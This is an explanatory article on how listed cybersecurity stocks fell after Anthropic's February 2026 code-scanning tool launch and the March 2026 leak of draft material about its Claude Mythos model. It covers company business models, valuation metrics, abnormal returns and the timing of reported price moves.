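# The fall in cybersecurity stocks after the Claude Mythos leak of March 2026

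## What the listed security companies sell and how their share prices are measured

On Friday 27 March 2026, shares in listed cybersecurity companies fell sharply, a day after the magazine Fortune reported on leaked drafts describing Claude Mythos, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. The shares had fallen similarly in February, and they fell again on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced the model. Investors feared that AI able to find flaws in software would take business from the companies that sell protection against those flaws. By November, several of these companies were worth far more than before the leak.

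How reasonable the fear was depends a good deal on the company, because cybersecurity companies do quite different jobs for the same customer.

### What each group sells

CrowdStrike and SentinelOne sell endpoint security, which is software on laptops and servers that detects and stops attacks as they happen. CrowdStrike's sensor is a small program that runs on each machine, records what other programs do and blocks activity that resembles an attack. CrowdStrike reports in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US companies must file, that 82% of its 2025 detections involved no malicious program. In those cases the intruders typed commands by hand, misused legitimate tools or logged in with stolen passwords. The figure is a vendor's count of what its own product caught, and it appears in a passage about the failings of rival products. Still, such intrusions are why endpoint security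 looks for suspicious behaviour and not only known malicious files.

Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet started out selling firewalls, which filter traffic between a company's internal network and the internet according to set rules. Fortinet claims 55% of the firewall market by units. It now earns most of its revenue from subscriptions and support, according to Morningstar's *Fortinet Inc*. So does Palo Alto, which brought in $2.67 billion from subscriptions and support and $738 million from products in its latest fiscal fourth quarter, SiliconANGLE reported. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive described a long move away from being a single-product firewall vendor.

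Zscaler and Cloudflare sell secure network access. A customer's traffic passes through the provider's data centres, which check it, so the customer needs less security hardware of its own. Morningstar's *Zscaler Inc* divides that company's products into secure access to external applications and secure access to internal ones. The internal kind lets an employee at home open a payroll system that has no address strangers on the internet could reach. Okta sells identity software, which checks who is logging in and what that person may open.

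Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 sell vulnerability management. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break in or cause damage, and these products scan a customer's systems for known flaws and rank them for repair. Tenable's *Form 10-K* describes traditional vulnerability management as work on publicly disclosed flaws, the ones numbered in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Such a scanner mostly checks which version of each program runs on each machine and compares the results with the catalogue. It does not search a program's code for mistakes that nobody has reported.

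Application security tools read a program's code to find flaws while developers are writing it or before they release it. None of the ten companies named above earns its money mainly from these tools, though several sell some. One Tenable product, for instance, looks for flaws during the design and build phases.

The groups overlap. CrowdStrike sells 33 products on one platform, including identity protection and vulnerability management, and half of its customers used six or more at the end of January 2026, according to its results published on 3 March (CrowdStrike, 2026). A threat to vulnerability management, Tenable's main product, is therefore also a threat to CrowdStrike, but to a much smaller share of its business.

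### The life of a flaw

Suppose a programmer at a firm that makes file-transfer software forgets to limit the length of a file name. Anyone who sends a long enough name can overwrite part of the server's memory and run commands there. An application security tool may flag the mistake while the code is still unfinished, when the repair takes minutes. Application security companies sell these tools to the firms that write the software. If the tool misses the mistake, the flawed program could go out to thousands of buyers.

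A flaw can go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a patch, a corrected version of the program, and the flaw is added to the CVE catalogue at about the time the patch comes out. If a criminal group or an intelligence service finds the flaw first, attacks may begin before the maker knows about it. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes publicly known. The ten listed companies earn little at this stage. Software makers, academic and commercial researchers, and freelancers who collect rewards have mostly been the ones to find new flaws.

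A patch has no effect until someone installs it. A large company may run the file-transfer program on forty servers, including a few its technicians have forgotten, and have thousands of other flaws to fix. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the patched version with the old one and work out what changed. Customers pay for vulnerability management to help them during the delay before a patch is installed. The scanner finds the forty servers, and the ranking helps the technicians decide whether to patch them tonight or next month.

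Now suppose an attacker reaches the server before the technicians do. A firewall or a secure access service may block access to the server, whether or not anybody knows about the flaw. But a server that has to accept files from strangers must stay reachable to some degree, so the attacker gets in. CrowdStrike's annual report describes what typically follows. The intruder gains a foothold on one machine, steals legitimate credentials, uses them to obtain wider permissions and move to other machines, and often downloads more malicious software. The intruder can then encrypt, destroy or quietly copy the company's data. Identity products guard against the use of stolen credentials, for example by demanding a second proof from whoever is logging in. Endpoint security works throughout the intrusion. Its sensor can raise an alarm when a file-transfer program suddenly starts to open password stores,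 even without any information about the overlong file name.

An AI model that finds flaws works at the writing and discovery stages, while the largest listed security companies earn most of their revenue from the later stages.

### ARR and the price-to-sales ratio

Security companies mostly sell subscriptions, so investors follow annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of all subscriptions in force on a given day. A customer who signs for three years at $3 million in total adds $1 million to ARR. According to CrowdStrike's *Explanation of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, the company counts every contract due to expire in the next twelve months as if the customer will renew it on the same terms. It also keeps a lapsed contract in the total while the two sides are still negotiating.

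ARR therefore changes slowly when customers lose confidence, because a customer who has decided to leave still counts in full. Net new ARR, the amount by which ARR grew in a quarter, responds sooner because it depends on what customers sign and cancel in those three months. In CrowdStrike's last results before the leak, ARR was $5.25 billion on 31 January 2026, up 24% from a year earlier. Net new ARR was $1.01 billion for the year and $331 million for the final quarter, up 47% from the same quarter a year before. Comparing the same quarter in each year is more useful because CrowdStrike's sales are concentrated at the end of its financial year. Its forecast for the following quarter implied net new ARR of only about $250 million.

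Analysts often measure how highly the market values such a company by its price-to-sales ratio, which is its market value divided by its yearly revenue. A ratio based on profit would be more natural, but it is meaningless when a company loses money. CrowdStrike made a net loss of $162.5 million in the year to January 2026 under standard accounting rules.

The sum is easy to do. CrowdStrike had 253.6 million shares at the end of February. On Tuesday 24 March Webull's *Why Is CrowdStrike Stock Falling Tuesday?* (2026) quoted the share at $396.57, down 4.05% on the day, which puts Monday's close at about $413. At that price all the shares together were worth about $104.8 billion. Revenue for the year was $4.81 billion, and

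104.8 ÷ 4.81 ≈ 21.8.

An investor was paying nearly $22 for each dollar of CrowdStrike's yearly sales. Some analysts use the coming year's expected revenue instead. CrowdStrike forecast about $5.9 billion, which lowers the ratio to roughly 18, so published ratios for the same company on the same day can differ. By either measure, the investor is paying mainly for future growth, and the price can move a lot on news that doesn't affect this year's sales. CrowdStrike's own target is $20 billion of ARR in its 2036 fiscal year.

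### The sector funds

News reports often use the fall in a cybersecurity exchange-traded fund (ETF) as the figure for the fall in "cybersecurity stocks". Such a fund holds shares in a range of security companies, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Four of these funds appear repeatedly in accounts of this episode, from Global X (BUG), First Trust (CIBR), Amplify (HACK) and iShares (IHAK).

The Global X fund tracks an index of at most forty companies, each of which gets at least half of its revenue from cybersecurity (Global X, 2026). The index weights companies by market value but caps each company's weight, which leaves more room for smaller companies (ETF Database, *Global X Cybersecurity ETF*). The First Trust fund tracks the Nasdaq CTA Cybersecurity Index, and its largest holdings include companies for which security is a sideline. The weights below are from shortly before the leak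 and come from Stock Analysis' *First Trust NASDAQ Cybersecurity ETF (CIBR)* (2026) and *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG)* (2026).

| Rank | First Trust (CIBR), 4 March 2026 | Global X (BUG), 27 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cisco, 9.49% | Palo Alto Networks, 10.70% |
| 2 | Palo Alto Networks, 7.53% | Akamai, 7.97% |
| 3 | Infosys, 7.40% | Fortinet, 7.74% |
| 4 | CrowdStrike, 7.23% | Check Point, 6.10% |
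| 5 | Broadcom, 7.12% | CrowdStrike, 5.51% |
| 6 | Thales, 5.06% | Gen Digital, 5.24% |

Cisco makes networking equipment, Infosys is an Indian IT services firm, Broadcom makes chips and business software, and Thales is a French defence group. Together they made up 29% of the First Trust fund. If those four shares were unchanged on a day when every other share in both funds fell by 6%, the Global X fund would lose 6% and the First Trust fund about 4.3%. A similar gap occurred in one week of February 2026, when one European cybersecurity fund lost 4.35% and another, more concentrated one lost 6.63%, according to Trackinsight's *Anthropic’s Claude Security Tool Pressures Cybersecurity ETFs* (2026).

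A large price move in one of a fund's small holdings also has little effect on the fund's price. Tenable made up 4.15% of the Global X fund at the end of February, so a 10% fall in Tenable alone would have lowered the fund's price by about 0.4%.

### Premarket, intraday and closing prices

Normal trading on the US exchanges runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. New York time. The closing price is the price at the end of that session, and the closing move is the change from one day's closing price to the next. An intraday move is the change at some moment during the session. Premarket quotes come from the hours before the opening, when few people trade, so a handful of orders can shift the price. For example, the First Trust fund closed at $84.48 on 26 May 2026, and at 4:44 a.m. the next day Stock Analysis showed a premarket quote 1.79% lower.

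Several different figures for a share's fall on the same day can all be accurate. For example, a share might close at $100 on Thursday, then on Friday trade at $94 before the market opens, fall to $91 during the day and close at $95. A reporter could write that it fell 6%, 9% or 5%. Articles written during a sell-off tend to give the intraday figure. The 4.05% drop reported for CrowdStrike on 24 March was an intraday figure, based on the price when the article was published. Changes between closing prices are better for comparing one day with another.

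Some funds hold foreign stocks such as Thales, which trades in Paris. The Paris market closes at around midday in New York, so news that breaks in the New York afternoon cannot affect Thales's price there until the next day.

Comparisons of CrowdStrike's share price over longer periods also need to account for a stock split. CrowdStrike (2026) announced the four-for-one split on 3 June, and the shares were due to trade on the new basis from 2 July. Holders received three extra shares for each one they held, so each share represented a quarter as much of the company as before. The March close of about $413 is equivalent to about $103 after the split. Comparing a price from a March article with one from November without dividing the March price by four would make the split look like a fall in the company's value.

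### Abnormal return

Shares fall on bad days for the whole market, too. To separate a company's own movement from the market's, economists calculate an abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return one would expect from the market's movement that day:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's return on the day (the percentage change from the previous close), and Rm is the same day's return on a market index such as the S&P 500. Beta (b) is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and a is the share's average daily return when the market does not move. Analysts estimate a and b by fitting a straight line through daily returns from a period before the event, often several months to a year long.

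The invented share above lost 5% on Friday, so R is −5%. Suppose the market lost 1.5% that day, and the earlier data give a = 0.05% and b = 1.2. The expected return is then 0.05 + 1.2 × (−1.5) = −1.75%, and the abnormal return is −5 − (−1.75) = −3.25%. About a third of the share's fall was expected given the market's fall. If the market had lost 4%, the expected return would have been −4.75% and the abnormal return only −0.25%.

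The size of an abnormal return depends on the index used. CrowdStrike fell 4% on 24 March, when other software shares were also falling after reports that Amazon was building an AI agent to automate some sales work. Much of CrowdStrike's drop would probably count as abnormal against the S&P 500, but less of it would against an index of software companies. The drop came two days before Fortune's report, which is a reason to compare any abnormal return with the same share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If those routinely reach 2% in either direction, a return of −3.25% is unusual but not unheard of. The formula also cannot separate the effects of two pieces of company news that arrive on the same day.

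## February 2026: a code-scanning tool sets off the first fall

### The "SaaSpocalypse"

Software shares were already falling before investors began to worry about security companies. A fund that tracks them, the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), lost 15% in January 2026, its worst month since 2008, according to The Edge Singapore. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, to automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. On Tuesday 3 February, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18%, and its British competitor RELX fell 14%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

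The press called the slump the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which is software rented by subscription. Investors feared that companies would use AI to write their own programs instead of renting them. They also feared that AI would let customers manage with fewer staff. Many suppliers charge a fixed amount per user, so a customer that cut staff would pay less even if it kept the same software.

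In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) considers the first fear overstated for most business software. Running and maintaining a program usually makes up most of its lifetime cost, 60% to 80% by common estimates, and AI reduces that cost less than it reduces the cost of writing code.

The plug-ins can explain only some of the slump. The software fund fell for the sixth straight day on 3 February, so the run had begun on 27 January, three days before Anthropic released the plug-ins. Malik (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*, traces the start to the launch of Claude Cowork itself and also mentions worry about the large sums the biggest technology companies planned to spend. By 20 February the fund was down 25% for the year, while an S&P 500 fund had lost 0.2%.

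Security shares were part of this decline. By 24 February the First Trust fund had fallen for seven weeks in a row, its longest losing streak since 2015, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Most of those weeks came before Anthropic announced any security product.

### What Anthropic announced

Claude Code Security searches a program's code for vulnerabilities and proposes a patch for each one it finds. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) presents the tool as an advance on static analysis, the usual automated method, which checks code for known kinds of mistakes. Static analysis works well for mistakes such as a password left in the code.

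It works less well when no single line is wrong. Suppose a payroll program asks for a password on its login page but sends a payslip to anyone who types in the payslip's web address. Both pages work, but the payslip page never checks whether the visitor has logged in. To notice this, a reviewer has to follow a request through the whole program. Anthropic said Claude could do this much as a human researcher would.

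Claude then tries to disprove each finding, which should remove some false alarms. The remaining findings appear on a dashboard with ratings for severity and confidence, and the code doesn't change until a developer approves the patch. This is application security work, which is at most a sideline for the large listed companies.

The launch was also small. Anthropic offered the tool as a "limited research preview" to business customers on two of its plans, with faster, free access for people who maintain open-source software. Competitors already had similar products. OpenAI had introduced one called Aardvark about four months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Claude's New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging* reported that GitHub, the code-hosting service, had offered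 AI-written fixes for years.

In the announcement, Anthropic said its researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier that month, to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source programs already in use, and that these had gone unnoticed for decades. Malik credits the finds to Claude Code Security, but Anthropic attributed them to its own team working with the model. The team was still sorting the findings and reporting them to the programs' maintainers.

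### Friday 20 February

Anthropic made the announcement at 1 p.m. New York time, and security shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga. At 2:30 p.m. CrowdStrike was down 5.87% at $397.34, according to Briefing.com's *S&P 500 Rises 0.6% as CIEN, EXE, APP Lead Gains* (2026). It closed at $388.60, down 7.9%. The Global X fund lost 4.9% and reached its lowest level since November 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026).

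The wider market rose, so it cannot have caused this fall. The S&P 500 gained 0.7% and the Nasdaq 0.9% on the day the Supreme Court struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026).

Barclays had cut its price target for CrowdStrike (its estimate of what the share should be worth) from $610 to $550, but that cannot explain why the identity companies Okta and SailPoint fell even further than CrowdStrike. According to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026), Barclays said the sell-off "seems incongruent" and did not attribute it to the tool's merits.

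The table shows the moves on Friday and the following Monday. The last column gives smaller Monday figures, which Digital Today took from CNBC and appear to be from earlier in the session.

| Company | Friday 20 February, close | Monday 23 February, close | Monday, apparently intraday |
|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | −9.4% | −9% | −6% |
| Okta | −9.2% | more than −6% | more than −4% |
| Cloudflare | −8.1% | more than −9% | −7% |
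| CrowdStrike | −7.9% | −9.85% | −9% |
| Zscaler | −5.5% | nearly −10% | −9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −1.5% | −3% | −2% |

Palo Alto fell only 1.5% on Friday, although Malik's headline put it among the casualties of the "AI scare". The headline covers the whole week, in which Palo Alto lost more than 10%. The share had already fallen by about 9% when Anthropic made its announcement on Friday. Earlier in the week, the company had published a weak quarterly report and cut its profit forecast for 2026. About half of Zscaler's weekly loss of just over 10% also came before Friday, but CrowdStrike lost 9.6% over the week, nearly all of it on Friday.

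JFrog, which sells tools for managing and checking software components, fell the most that day. It lost nearly 25%, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as the application security companies with the most to lose from such a tool. None of them is publicly traded, which may be one reason why so much of the selling fell on JFrog. Okta, an identity company, fell 9.2%, even though Claude Code Security did nothing that a customer might otherwise buy from Okta, and CSIS counts identity companies among those largely insulated from the tool. Investors seem to have sold the whole sector that afternoon, with little regard to what each company did.

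### Monday 23 and Tuesday 24 February

The selling spread on Monday. CrowdStrike fell 9.85% to close at $350.33, according to Zacks' *CrowdStrike Holdings (CRWD) Dips More Than Broader Market* (2026). B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported that Tenable and Netskope, a competitor of Zscaler, each lost 12%, while SentinelOne and Fortinet each lost more than 4%. Tenable's vulnerability management is closer to Anthropic's tool than most CrowdStrike products are.

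CSIS reports that CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell around 11% on the same day. For CrowdStrike, this must be an intraday figure. Marketlog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc. (CRWD)* (2026) puts the stock's lowest price on Monday at $342.72, 11.8% below Friday's close. CapEdge's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Share Price* still listed that as the twelve-month low around early May.

This time the whole market fell too, with the S&P 500 losing 1%. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) attributes the fall to tariffs and the fear of AI. The President had raised his newest global tariff from 10% to 15%, according to Briefing.com's *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026).

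Anthropic also said its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM's shares closed down more than 13%, Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* reported. An investor who sold CrowdStrike on Monday might have been reacting to Friday's code-scanning tool, to IBM's fall or to the tariffs.

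CrowdStrike's abnormal return allows for the market's part in this. CapEdge lists the share's beta as 1.07. If the small constant a is left at zero, the expected return was about +0.7% on Friday and −1.1% on Monday:

Friday: −7.9 − 0.7 ≈ −8.7%

Monday: −9.85 − (−1.1) ≈ −8.7%

(The Friday sum uses unrounded figures.) After adjusting for the market, CrowdStrike did equally badly on both days, and the market's move explains Monday's larger headline fall. Monday's abnormal return would be smaller if measured against an index of software shares, which also fell steeply that day.

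The selling paused on Tuesday, when Anthropic held an event for business customers and announced partnerships with several of the companies whose shares it had hurt. Reuters' *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026) names FactSet, the London Stock Exchange Group and Salesforce's Slack among the partners. Shares in Thomson Reuters, whose chief executive spoke at the event, rose 11%, according to the Law Gazette.

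CrowdStrike's shares did not see a similar rise. They traded between $345.11 and $360.90 and closed at $350.25, eight cents below Monday's close, according to Marketlog. The company's chief executive, George Kurtz, had earlier argued that AI increases the need for security.

Some other security shares recovered a little. Benzinga put the losses since the announcement at nearly 17% for CrowdStrike, 13% for Okta and 11% for Zscaler. Okta and Zscaler had each lost about 15% over Friday and Monday, so Okta must have risen roughly 2% on Tuesday and Zscaler 4% or 5%. Benzinga also gave a loss of 8.6% for Palo Alto, which is hard to reconcile with the daily moves. Palo Alto lost about 4.5% over Friday and Monday, so it would have had to drop another 4% on Tuesday, when software shares were recovering. The figure may include some of the earlier loss after the company's results.

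### An event study of the same days

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, measured how the share prices of 31 companies reacted to Anthropic news in early 2026. The study is about modernising old software such as COBOL programs. Its main window includes 23 and 24 February, but none of the companies is a security vendor, and the launch of Claude Code Security is not among the events studied.

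Gong sorted the companies into three groups. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, are service vendors that earn money by maintaining or replacing old systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may still depend on those systems. The other seven, including Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, are a control group of large software and infrastructure companies.

For each company, Gong added up the abnormal returns over three trading days, from the day before the event to the day after. Gong measured these returns against the average return of the seven control companies instead of a general index like the S&P 500, so the control group's average abnormal return is always zero.

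| Event | Service vendors (8) | Financial users (16) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on Claude Code for service companies | −2.22% | −0.97% |
| 24 February: Gong's date for the spread of the COBOL news | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | −0.04% | −3.06% |

In February the vendors' shares fell the most, which is consistent with investors thinking AI would take over the vendors' work. Shares in the financial companies fell too, even though cheaper modernisation should save those companies money.

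Most of the reaction measured in February came on Monday the 23rd, when IBM fell 13%. When Gong counted only the 24th and 25th, the vendors' loss shrank from 6.39% to 0.92%, and the financial companies showed a gain of 0.26%. IBM was one of eight companies in its group, so its fall alone could account for about 1.6 points of the group's average loss.

Gong also ran a regression to test whether the type of company mattered after controlling for other differences. Service vendors lost an extra 2.6 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = −1.95). A score for how often a company's filings mention old technology had no clear effect. Companies in one industry also tend to rise and fall together, so eight vendors provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory. The results offer some evidence that AI news moved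 share prices that week, but they cannot show how much of CrowdStrike's fall was due to Claude Code Security.

### The shares before the leak

CrowdStrike's results of 3 March beat analysts' expectations, with quarterly revenue up 23% from a year earlier and adjusted earnings per share up 38%. The shares rose 4.2% the next day, according to Barchart. But the quarter had ended on 31 January, almost three weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, so these figures could not show whether customers were turning to the tool. The company's forecast is more useful, because managers already knew about the tool when they raised their outlook for annual recurring revenue in the coming year.

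The good results did not return CrowdStrike's shares to their earlier level. On 25 March, Barchart reported that CrowdStrike was down 16.2% for the year and 30.7% below its 12 November 2025 high of $566.90. Palo Alto was down 14.7% for the year, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost 4%.

Those percentages put CrowdStrike's share price at about $393, which was 12% above its close on 24 February but 7% below its close on 19 February, the day before Anthropic announced Claude Code Security. They also imply that the stock began the year at about $469, so it had already fallen 10% before the announcement.

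By the time CrowdStrike had regained about three-fifths of what it lost between 19 and 24 February, it had also published strong results and a higher forecast. CSIS takes the rebound in security shares as a sign that the market had overreacted, but either the results or the forecast could have lifted CrowdStrike's shares even if the first reaction had been reasonable.

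## The leaked drafts and the trading day of 27 March 2026

### How the files became public

Anthropic publishes its blog through a content management system, which staff use to write pages, upload pictures and choose when to publish each item. The system kept all uploaded files in one central store and made each one public, usually with its own web address, unless someone set it to private. Nobody had done this for a large number of files.

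The unpublished files did not appear on Anthropic's website, but anyone who knew how to send requests to the store could see and download its contents without a login. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) put the number of such files at close to 3,000, based on a count by Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge cybersecurity researcher whom Fortune had asked to assess the material. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had also located and reviewed the documents.

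Most of the files were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos. A few were more sensitive, including an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave and a PDF describing a two-day retreat for the heads of large European companies at an eighteenth-century manor in the English countryside. Everything Fortune quoted about the new model came from what appeared to be a single draft blog post. Higgins, writing for IT Brew, referred to almost 3,000 documents "on the model", which greatly overstates how much Anthropic had revealed about it.

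Fortune told Anthropic about the files on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed public access to the data store. A spokesperson blamed human error in setting up the system and said the files did not involve customer data or Anthropic's core infrastructure. The spokesperson also said Claude had nothing to do with the mistake. Claude's involvement was an obvious possibility because Anthropic had boasted of using it to automate much of its own software development.

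Fortune published Nolan's two articles at 10:25 and 10:27 p.m. New York time that night, more than six hours after the exchanges had closed. Investors could first react in a normal trading session on Friday morning.

### The draft post

The draft was laid out as a web page, with headings and a publication date, and Nolan took it to be part of a planned product launch. Anthropic said in the draft that it had finished training Claude Mythos, which it described as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed".

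The draft also used a second name, Capybara. Anthropic was then selling its models in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the largest and most expensive. Capybara was to be a fourth tier above Opus, more capable and more expensive. Nolan concluded that Mythos and Capybara appeared to refer to the same model. The new model scored "dramatically higher" on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.6, which had found the 500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported in February.

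The passages on security mattered most to investors. Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It expected later models to be able to exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to give the model first to selected organisations so they could strengthen their code before such attacks began. It also intended to tell defenders what it learned about the risks. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

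The published passages were mainly about attackers, and none announced a product that would compete with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had launched a product.

Some market coverage blurred the difference. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) explained the leak by describing Claude Code Security, the tool from February. StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) said investors feared a model so good at detecting threats that customers would need fewer security services. Some investors may have feared this, but the quoted parts of the draft were about exploiting flaws, which is a different task from detecting an attack in progress.

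Even the most repeated phrase about the model, "unprecedented cybersecurity risks", may not be Anthropic's wording. Nolan used it without quotation marks to summarize the company's view. By Friday, Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, who relayed Bloomberg's coverage for the news site Oninvest, were presenting it as a quotation from the draft.

### What Anthropic confirmed and what nobody could check

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the company was developing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning ...". The spokesperson called it a step change and the most capable model Anthropic had built. A small group of customers was already testing it, the spokesperson said, and Anthropic was being deliberate about the release because of the model's strength.

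By Friday morning it was clear that the model existed, but the stronger claims about it were still in doubt. In the statements Fortune quoted, the spokesperson did not repeat the claims that the model was far ahead of its rivals in cyber capabilities or that attackers would soon outpace defenders. Those claims rested on a draft that Anthropic might still have changed, and the company described the leaked files as early drafts of content it was considering for publication.

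Outsiders had almost no way to check the leaked claims. The published passages contained no test scores, no count of vulnerabilities found and no example of an attack. They also contained no information on how much expert help the model needed, what it would cost or when other customers could buy it. "Dramatically higher" might mean that the model found a few more flaws than Opus 4.6 or many times more. Only Anthropic and the early customers had used the model. Within 48 hours, people on social media were claiming that it had ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos* listed this among the unverified claims.

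Investors still had some reasons to take the draft seriously. Nolan pointed out that in February OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high capability" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Anthropic had also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Investors could reasonably believe that a stronger model would be more useful to attackers, even without knowing how much stronger this one was.

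### Friday by the clock

Security shares had risen on Thursday, before the news. CrowdStrike gained 1.8% to close at $392.62, Palo Alto gained 2.0% to $156.36, and Fortinet gained 2.7% to $81.03. Friday's percentage changes are measured from these higher prices. The Thursday figures come from Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026), *Palo Alto Networks, Inc. (PANW) NASDAQ* (2026) and *Fortinet, Inc. (FTNT) NASDAQ* (2026).

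In the first widely copied figures, CrowdStrike was down 6.0%, Palo Alto 4.6% and the Global X fund 2.7%. Digital Today took them from the financial blog ZeroHedge and said they were from before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Another blog, Awesome Capital (2026), gave the same figures as moves "this morning".

Wallstreetcn's *AI's Next Shock* (2026) also used these figures, but described them in one place as premarket moves and in another as moves at the market open. They were more likely premarket moves, because they do not match the opening prices. The copied figures were falls of 4.6% for Palo Alto and 4.0% for Fortinet, but Palo Alto opened 5.6% down and Fortinet 1.7% down.

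AllMind's *Cybersecurity stocks plunge as Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’ leak sparks AI fear* gives a second early set of figures, with CrowdStrike down 7%, Palo Alto down 6% and Fortinet down about 3%. The summary also reported that US stock futures were slightly lower. Reporters usually quote futures, which are contracts on the later level of an index, before the exchanges open, so the share prices were probably premarket too. The two sets differ for every company that appears in both because premarket trading is thin.

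**The opening and the morning low.** CrowdStrike opened at $370.85, 5.5% below Thursday's close, then fell to $361.81, 7.8% below that close. Palo Alto was down as much as 8.2%. Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026) reported both losses from early trading, along with 9.5% for Zscaler and more than 13% for Tenable. The CrowdStrike and Palo Alto losses match the day's lows in the price histories, so neither share fell further in the afternoon.

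By 11:15 a.m. the shares had recovered somewhat. CrowdStrike was then down 5.4% and Tenable 8.3%, according to *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (Sharecast News, 2026). At 11:38 a.m., *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported losses of 5% for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto and 6% for Okta and Zscaler. The Global X fund, which had been down 6.1%, was down around 4% by the end of the morning.

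The stocks recovered no further in the afternoon. StockStory reported CrowdStrike at $368.69, down 6.1%, and it closed at $369.58, down 5.9%. Palo Alto closed down 6.0%. The wider market was also falling, on geopolitical worries and weaker consumer sentiment, according to VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful* (2026).

CrowdStrike closed only 0.3% below its opening price and Palo Alto only 0.4% below, so almost all of their loss from Thursday's close came before the normal session began. Fortinet, by contrast, lost 1.7% overnight and another 1.9% during the session.

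Investors traded about 6 million CrowdStrike shares on Friday, up from 2.4 million on Thursday but below the 15.1 million traded on 23 February. They also traded more options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026) counts about 72,400 CrowdStrike contracts on Friday, up from 29,600 the day before.

Option prices also reflect how much traders expect a share price to move, because an option costs more when large swings are likely. The usual measure of this, implied volatility, rose from 46.6% to 50.4% for CrowdStrike after the leak. That was still below the 58.3% recorded on 3 March, when the company released its routine quarterly results.

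### Why the reported figures differ

The table puts the figures in order of time. All of them are changes from Thursday's close.

| Company or fund | Premarket, from Digital Today | Low for the day or morning | 11:15 a.m., from Sharecast News, unless marked | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −6.0% | −7.8%, Stoculator | −5.4% | −5.9%, Stoculator |
| Palo Alto Networks | −4.6% | −8.2%, Stoculator | −5.5% | −6.0%, Stoculator |
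| Zscaler | −4.7% | −9.5%, Wallstreetcn | −5.6% | more than −5%, VPNCentral |
| Fortinet | −4.0% | −5.7%, Stoculator | – | −3.5%, Stoculator |
| Cloudflare | −3.9% | −4.8%, Maliarenko and Saifutdinova | – | −3.4%, VPNCentral |
| Okta | −4.3% | – | −6% at 11:38, Kumaresan | – |
| Tenable | – | more than −13%, Wallstreetcn | −8.3% | – |
| Global X fund (BUG) | −2.7% | −6.1%, Wallstreetcn | about −4% at midday, Wallstreetcn | −4.5%, VPNCentral |

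Reports that CrowdStrike fell 7%, 6% or 5% were all accurate when written. The shares were down 7% in some premarket trading and again as they fell to or recovered from the morning low. They were down about 5% in the late morning and closed down about 6%, a smaller loss than on either 20 or 23 February.

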